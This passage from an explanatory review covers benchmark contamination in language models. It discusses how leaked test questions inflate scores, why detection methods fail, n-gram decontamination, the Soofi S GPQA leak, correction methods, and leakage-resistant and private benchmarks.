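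Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, inserted five copies of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, near the start of a further round of pretraining. The models had between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. Scores rose sharply, but as training continued they fell almost to the level of models trained without these copies.

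The gap came back when the team trained both groups on clean maths and programming problems. The contaminated models usually led by 2 to 4 points, whether the team used fine-tuning on worked solutions or reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Fine-tuning widened the gap only on the leaked tests. Reinforcement learning also widened it on related tests that had not leaked, so part of that gain may be real skill. The gaps are small, and the error bars don't include the variation between training runs.

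Schaeffer and colleagues found the opposite effect when they fine-tuned heavily contaminated models on separate MATH problems, which made the models worse at predicting the leaked solutions. The effect of fine-tuning seems to depend on the number of leaked copies and the type of training. Neither study tested whether later training brings back leaked multiple-choice answers.

### Detecting leaks without the training data

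Many detection methods compare a model's confidence on questions that may have leaked with its confidence on similar questions that it hasn't trained on. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that such methods gave the right result in only 201 of 335 tests (60%). *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes two reasons these methods fail. The comparison questions may differ in content, which would make a model more confident on one set even without a leak, or the sample may be too small to reveal a leak that affects only some of the questions.

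Detection is even harder for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers rarely publish the reasoning used in training, so outsiders can't check how familiar a model is with that text. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detection methods on models deliberately trained on benchmark questions with worked reasoning. Several methods detected the leak at first. After a short period of reinforcement learning, most of them became less accurate, although the models' scores were still inflated.

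When the team instead took models that already reasoned well and fine-tuned them on the leaked questions as the last step of training, almost all the detection methods did little better than chance. The models had become more confident on similar questions they had never trained on, so comparing their confidence on the leaked and unseen questions no longer revealed the leak.

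## Removing leaked questions and building tests that resist leakage

Outsiders often can't tell whether a model was trained on a test, but developers can search their own training data for test questions and delete them before training. They usually do this with n-gram matching, which finds runs of n consecutive words or tokens that also occur in a test question.

### Searching the training data

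In 2026, the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six open language models. The team's report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes how its program searched the training data for test questions:

1. It splits each test item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a reading passage.
2. It looks in every training document for runs of eight tokens that also occur in a question.
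3. When it finds one, it extends the match token by token.
4. It scores the overlap. Rare runs count for more than common ones, short items have to match more closely, and copying a complete item adds more to the score than copying its question alone.
5. If the score is 0.85 or higher, it removes the whole document.

The team removed 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches, where a match is one document paired with one test item. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, made up 84.6% of the matches. This is partly because MMLU is so large, but MMLU also had more matches per question, roughly eight compared with three for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. At least 10,000 documents matched both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, since the document counts for the two tests add up to more than the total removed.

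Matches were rare, affecting at most 0.026% of documents in any of the datasets, but a few copies of a question can be enough to raise a score. The K2 Team acknowledges that the search also misses reworded or translated questions. In an invented example that counts words instead of tokens, the test question is "Which organ of the human body produces the hormone insulin?"

| Text in the training data | Longest run shared with the question |
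|---|---|
| Which organ of the human body produces the hormone insulin? | 10 words |
| Which organ in the human body makes the hormone insulin? | 3 words |
| Welches Organ des menschlichen Körpers produziert das Hormon Insulin? | 1 word |

Changing two words in a leaked question is enough to hide it from a search for matching eight-word runs, but a model trained on the reworded question still learns the same answer. A search for three-word runs would find the reworded question, but it would also flag every document that shares a common phrase with it, such as "the human body".

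### The reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

A leak of this kind came to light in July 2026, shortly after a German consortium released Soofi S, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. Its training data included practice questions that the developers had reworded from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that these included questions from GPQA, the difficult science test, in English and German.

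GPQA has no training portion. All its questions are in a single set, which Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The consortium's program selected training data by label, so it included GPQA. The same mistake added three other benchmarks to the training data, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model.

The developers saw no warning sign during training. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% over the last quarter of training, while the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose by 18.3 points. Outsiders found the leak by reading the published data, which they could not have done with a closed model.

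It isn't clear how much the leak raised the score. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported at launch that Soofi S scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA-Diamond than Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model with the same architecture. Its lead was only 1.1 points on MMLU's science and technology subjects, and it was 0.2 points behind on MMLU-Pro. The larger lead on GPQA-Diamond suggests that the leak helped, but Soofi S also led by 15 points on a set of competition maths problems with no reported leak.

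The consortium withdrew its GPQA results and recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared. It now checks each dataset against a list of portions that are safe to use, and searches the final training data for n-gram matches. Checking against the list would have prevented this leak, but the n-gram search might well have missed it because the questions were reworded. For the same reason, the K2 Team's finding of no matches for GPQA-Diamond doesn't rule out reworded copies.

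### Correcting a contaminated model

Once a model has trained on leaked questions, retraining it without them is expensive. Researchers have tried to correct its answers instead.

Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, leave the question's text and the model's weights unchanged. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Their method adds a small correction δ to each of these numbers:

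δ = ζ × tanh(G)

Here G is the output of a small second network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no number can change by more than ζ, which is set to 0.001. The second network is trained to bring the contaminated model's answer probabilities closer to those of a cleaner reference model, usually the same model before the contaminated fine-tuning.

The table shows accuracy in percent on MMLU questions that the contaminated models had seen three times during fine-tuning.

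| Model | Without the leak | With the leak | With the leak, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1 | 89.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 67.0 | 90.5 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.6 | 92.1 | 74.1 |

The correction removed nearly all the inflation for Mistral but only about half for the other two models. It also lowered scores by 0.9 to 4.1 points on a different benchmark that had not leaked.

In *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) ran a harder check, using unleaked questions from the same benchmark. They fine-tuned two small models on a random half of MMLU-Pro, then tested them on both halves.

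Their own method needs five copies of the contaminated model, trained on the same data in different orders. The copies tend to disagree more about memorised answers than about answers the model would have known anyway. If p is the probability that a model gives the correct answer, and σ is the standard deviation of that probability across the five copies, then

corrected probability = (1 − 2σ) × p

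With σ = 0.2, for example, a probability of 90% falls to 54%, and the other options share the difference. Sun and colleagues call this debiasing. In a second version, called unlearning, they train the model itself to produce the corrected probabilities.

The table compares these methods with shuffling the options or rewording the questions, and gives accuracy in percent. The first row is for models that trained on the other half of the test instead.

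| Treatment | Llama 3.2 3B, leaked half | Llama 3.2 3B, unleaked half | Qwen2.5 3B, leaked half | Qwen2.5 3B, unleaked half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 43.4 | – | 44.8 | – |
| Leak, no correction | 60.6 | 42.2 | 69.4 | 46.0 |
| Options shuffled | 53.1 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 45.1 |
| Reworded | 58.1 | 42.3 | 64.3 | 45.1 |
| Shuffled and reworded | 51.8 | 41.5 | 53.3 | 44.3 |
| Chai and colleagues' method | 42.7 | 32.0 | 49.8 | 35.6 |
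| Debiasing | 43.7 | 30.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Unlearning | 52.1 | 33.3 | 57.5 | 38.0 |

Shuffling the options leaves 9.7 of the 17.2 points of inflation for Llama and 10.3 of the 24.6 for Qwen. So these models had memorised more than the position or label of the correct answer. Rewording alone leaves about four-fifths or more of the inflation.

The stronger corrections do much better on the leaked half, but they lower scores on the unleaked half, which needed no correction, by 8 to 13 points. The debiasing formula can only reduce the probability of the correct answer, so any disagreement between the copies lowers accuracy, whether or not the question leaked. Chai and colleagues' method may do badly on the unleaked half because it pulls the model towards a version that was not trained on any MMLU-Pro questions.

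An overall score can hide these errors. After unlearning, Llama averages 42.7% over the two halves, almost exactly the 42.8% that the Llama models average on questions they haven't seen. But its score is 8.7 points too high on the leaked half and 8.9 points too low on the other.

Both methods also require more access than outsiders usually have. Chai and colleagues' method requires the model's weights and a cleaner reference model. The other method requires a developer to release several trained copies.

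### MMLU-Pro and MMLU-CF

Other researchers have replaced the test. MMLU-Pro (2024) builds on MMLU with questions that require more reasoning and ten options instead of four, which makes guessing less useful. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 64% on average with ten options, compared with 70% with four. The extra options also widen the score gap between models. If one model knows 10 percentage points more of the answers than another and both guess the rest, its average score is 7.5 points higher with four options and 9 points higher with ten.

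MMLU-Pro's harder questions also leave more room for scores to improve. In Droste and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B scored 81.9% on MMLU's science and technology subjects and 60.3% on MMLU-Pro. But MMLU-Pro is public, so it can leak just as MMLU did. The K2 Team found 49,468 matches for MMLU-Pro. Developers of open models, including the teams behind K2-Horizon and Soofi S, still use both tests.

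Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLU-CF*, tried to prevent leakage. Their team at Microsoft Research collected 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public websites and narrowed them down to 20,000, using language models to rate difficulty and check quality. They then changed the questions in three ways:

- GPT-4o reworded each question.
- They shuffled the options.
- In about half of the questions, they replaced a random option with "None of the other choices". If they replaced the correct option, this became the correct answer.

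The benchmark has 10,000 public questions and 10,000 private ones, and developers can submit a model for testing on the private set. All the models tested for the paper scored about the same on both sets, so a model that later does much better on the public set was probably trained on it.

Every model in their comparison scored lower on MMLU-CF than on MMLU. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

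| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 92.3 | 80.3 | −12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 73.4 | −14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.3 | 68.8 | −17.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.3 | 71.6 | −13.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.2 | 63.9 | −11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1 | 57.1 | −11.0 |

These drops don't measure how much leakage had raised the MMLU scores, because MMLU-CF is also a harder test. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose fewer easy questions, and they acknowledge that "None of the other choices" makes questions more difficult. They also applied the same three changes to MMLU itself, which helps to separate the causes. These are GPT-4o's scores, in percent:

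| Version of the questions | MMLU | MMLU-CF |
|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | 88.0 | 79.8 |
| Reworded | 86.1 | 78.6 |
| Reworded and shuffled | 85.0 | 77.9 |
| Reworded, shuffled and with replaced options | 79.8 | 73.4 |

GPT-4o's score dropped by 14.6 points. Of that drop, 8.2 points were there before any of the changes, 4.5 came from replacing answer options, and only 1.9 came from rewording and shuffling.

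Rewording questions and shuffling their options lowered GPT-4o's score on MMLU by 3.0 points, 1.1 points more than on MMLU-CF. The gap was 1.6 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. A larger drop on MMLU would be expected if more of it had leaked, but the gaps are small, and shuffling could also hurt more on MMLU if more of its questions list their options in a logical order. Leakage could also have a larger effect than these gaps suggest, since rewording and shuffling together left a third to a half of the score inflation in place in Sun and colleagues' models.

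That result also reveals a weakness in MMLU-CF. Its private questions are rewritten versions of questions on public websites, so a model may have trained on the originals.

### Publishing questions without their text

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. This relies on a difference between running a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and training one.

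Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing each question's KV cache and correct answer, but not its text. The KV cache contains the intermediate results, called keys and values, that a Transformer stores for every token in every layer as it reads a prompt. To write an answer, the model needs only this cache and one further set of numbers for the last token. Standard training, however, requires the tokens themselves, because the model learns by predicting each one from those before it.

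A cache made by one model can't be used directly by another, so they suggest creating it with a widely used model and translating it mathematically for others. They cite evidence that different models represent text in similar ways, but present no experiments showing that a translated cache gives the same benchmark score as the original text. A poor translation would lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. The format also doesn't suit models that aren't Transformers, and would be a problem even for Soofi S, because most of its layers that relate tokens to one another use a different design.

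The text also might not stay secret. Researchers have reconstructed prompts from the caches of some older designs, though the attack works much less well on many newer ones. A simpler attack might be to load the cache and tell the model to repeat the question. If the text did stay secret, outside reviewers could not check the questions the way Gema and colleagues did when they found so many errors in MMLU.

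### Private tests and saturation

Keeping a test private can prevent leakage, but the test can still become saturated as models get better at the subject. A test is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest score yet reached, that it can no longer tell them apart. Contamination can make a test look less saturated if one model has trained on the questions and scores well above the rest.

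Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 benchmarks. They take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, and divide it by an estimate of its standard error, SE:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

The result is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning 0.7 or above.

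That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the error. To keep very large tests from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a test with 14,000 questions. The gap is nearly six ordinary standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. But the formula treats the test as if it had only 118 questions, which gives a saturation of 0.75. When the researchers used the full number of questions instead, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but only 18% of them remained in the same saturation category.

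They found no meaningful difference between public and private tests, and advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone to prevent saturation. However, only four of the 60 tests were private, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit from secrecy. The result also doesn't show whether secrecy prevents leakage.

Expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that expert curation helps, but the crowdsourced tests were also older, and older tests tended to be more saturated. Some expert-made tests have stayed unsaturated for years, which is some evidence that curation helps but doesn't separate its effect from that of age.

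A test's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation, and larger tests were less saturated. Part of the size effect comes from the saturation formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, so the same gap between models counts as less saturation.
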